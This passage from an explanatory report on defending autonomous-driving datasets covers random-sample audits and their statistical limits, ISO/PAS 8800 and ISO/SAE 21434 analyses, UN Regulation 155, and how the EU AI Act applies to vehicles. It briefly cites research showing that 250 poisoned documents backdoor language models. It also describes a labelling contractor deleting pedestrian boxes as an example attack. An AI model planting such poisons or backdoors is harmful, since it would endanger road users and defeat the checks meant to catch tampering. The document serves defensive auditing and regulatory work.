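Planted poisons don't reveal attacks that the planters didn't think of. For those, reviewers can inspect a random sample of the data that passed the screening. If a share $p$ of the frames is poisoned, the probability of finding none in $n$ random frames is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

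$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a check of 3,000 frames finds no poison, the upper limit on the share of poisoned frames is about 0.1%. An archive of a million frames could still contain 1,000 poisoned ones, four times the 250 documents that were enough to backdoor language models of every size Souly and colleagues tested.

The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every poison. If they recognise only a share $s$, it becomes roughly $3/(ns)$. Zeng's annotators recognised at most 14% of correctly labelled poisons. At that rate, the limit for the same audit is about 7,100 poisoned frames. The annotators' false-alarm rate would also mean that about 270 clean frames need a second look. Test poisons in the audit sample can show how well a team's own reviewers recognise them.

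A stricter limit takes much more work. The table assumes 30 seconds per frame and reviewers who recognise every poison.

| Limit in a million frames | Clean frames needed | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 poisoned | about 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 250 poisoned | about 12,000 | 100 hours |
| 25 poisoned | about 113,000 | 940 hours |

Reviewers have to draw each frame separately from the whole archive, because 3,000 consecutive frames at ten frames per second cover only five minutes of driving. They also learn almost nothing about rare groups from a random sample. If 12 of every 100,000 images show a wheelchair user, a sample of 3,000 will contain an average of 0.36 such images, so reviewers should look at all the images of such a group.

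If the audit finds one poisoned sample, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%. More importantly, the team then has an example it can trace and use to search for others.

### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers driving datasets in some detail but doesn't specify how clean a dataset must be. Its introduction explains that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements to achieve an acceptably low risk. Each project has to make its own argument that its system is safe. The scope published by ISO covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but doesn't mention deliberate attacks.

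*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the binding requirements for data. A team must define a life cycle from gathering the data to maintaining it. Within that life cycle, the team must carry out a dataset safety analysis, which identifies how and why the dataset could be inadequate, and whether this could violate a safety requirement. The team then writes dataset requirements with countermeasures and links them to the safety requirements of the AI system.

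Abbaspour and colleagues describe four methods for the analysis. One, HAZOP, applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For example, "no" might lead a team to ask what happens if the dataset has no pedestrians at night. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident, such as a car hitting a wheelchair user, to possible causes in the data. Neither method assumes an attacker, but a team can include one by asking who could cause each fault on purpose.

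In Hawkins's worked example, the project sets the thresholds, not the standard. The car must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames, and the model needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A team could set limits for poisoning in the same way, such as a recall of at least 90% for every kind of planted poison and no poison in 12,000 audited frames.

Some of the example's methods would also help against poisoning. Reviewers check a random sample of the labels, and people outside the development team build the dataset for the final test. Other steps would need more care. The developers start from a network previously used in a self-driving truck because its features are similar, but that network could contain a backdoor. They also merge several rare wildlife signs into one class to balance the data. Merging wheelchair users into "pedestrian" would likewise make a dataset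 look balanced without adding any examples of wheelchair users.

A numerical requirement can also fail to measure what matters. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires at least 10,000 annotated images, so that 10,000 pass and 9,999 fail. A dataset could meet this rule even if all 10,000 images were poisoned.

### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155

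Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity, which has separate rules. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes a threat analysis and risk assessment in which engineers list what needs protection, imagine how someone could attack it, rate the damage and the feasibility, and decide how to treat the risk. For a driving dataset, they might consider a labelling contractor who deletes the boxes around people with yellow squares. The damage would be severe, and the attack is easy for someone who edits labels every day. To treat the risk, the engineers could have a second contractor check a sample and also use planted poisons. They would find it harder to rate how likely the attack is, because there are no confirmed cases in driving.

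UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it, including EU members. A carmaker needs a certified system for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) points out that the regulation doesn't address AI and that the standard ISO/SAE 21434 has no guidelines specific to it. The duty to manage risk is broad enough that an approval authority could still ask how a carmaker protects its training data, but neither document describes what a good answer would be.

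Alagarswamy and colleagues, who include staff of the car-parts maker ZF and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed 50 audit requirements to fill such gaps. One requires the training, test and evaluation datasets to be independent of one another. The researchers described data poisoning as a threat but left fairness for later work.

More recent industry advice is still general. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, Wallace Ruiz, of the testing company DEKRA, recommends data validation, version control and integrity checks against poisoning, and says companies need to adapt their threat analysis and testing to AI. He also says that SESIP, a security certification scheme, still lacks a catalogue of AI attack methods, among other things. His draft requirement for resisting manipulated inputs leaves the permitted error blank.

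### Vehicles under the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health and safety or lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires appropriate measures against attacks on training data and explicitly mentions data poisoning, but neither article sets a numerical limit.

However, these duties don't apply directly to cars. The Act lists existing product laws in two sections of an annex, and the law on vehicle type approval, Regulation 2018/858, is in Section B. An amendment adopted in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps this separation. For high-risk systems in Section B products, only Article 6(1), which classifies them, Article 60a, on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112 apply. (Rules on supervised test environments can follow once the product law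 contains the high-risk requirements.)

Article 107 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles under Regulation 2018/858. This obligation has applied since 27 July 2026, but it does not bind carmakers. The Act also amends Regulation 2019/2144 on vehicle safety, according to its title, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

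According to the amendment's introductory text, the product laws are expected to include matching requirements "in due course", but it gives no date for vehicles. The Commission's rules for machinery, which the amendment moves to Section B, must apply by 2 August 2028. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by a transport industry partnership, gives the same date for the high-risk duties of vehicle safety components, but this doesn't fit the legal text.

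The amendment also affects fairness measurements. The new Article 4a lets developers process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data wouldn't work. They must not share the data with other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a isn't among the articles that apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, although ERTICO presents it as an option for mobility providers. A carmaker may therefore need a different legal basis for labelling pedestrians by skin tone or disability. Where the article does apply, a team should finish its last round of removals before deleting the group labels, because it can't measure the gaps again without them.

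| Document | Data poisoning | Bias between groups | Numerical threshold for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not named in its scope | Introduction refers to a separate technical report on bias | None; each project sets its own |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No AI-specific guidance | Not covered | None |
| UN Regulation 155 | Covered at most by the general duty to manage risk | Not covered | None |
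| AI Act, high-risk duties | Named in Article 15 | Named in Article 10 | None; the duties don't apply directly to vehicles |
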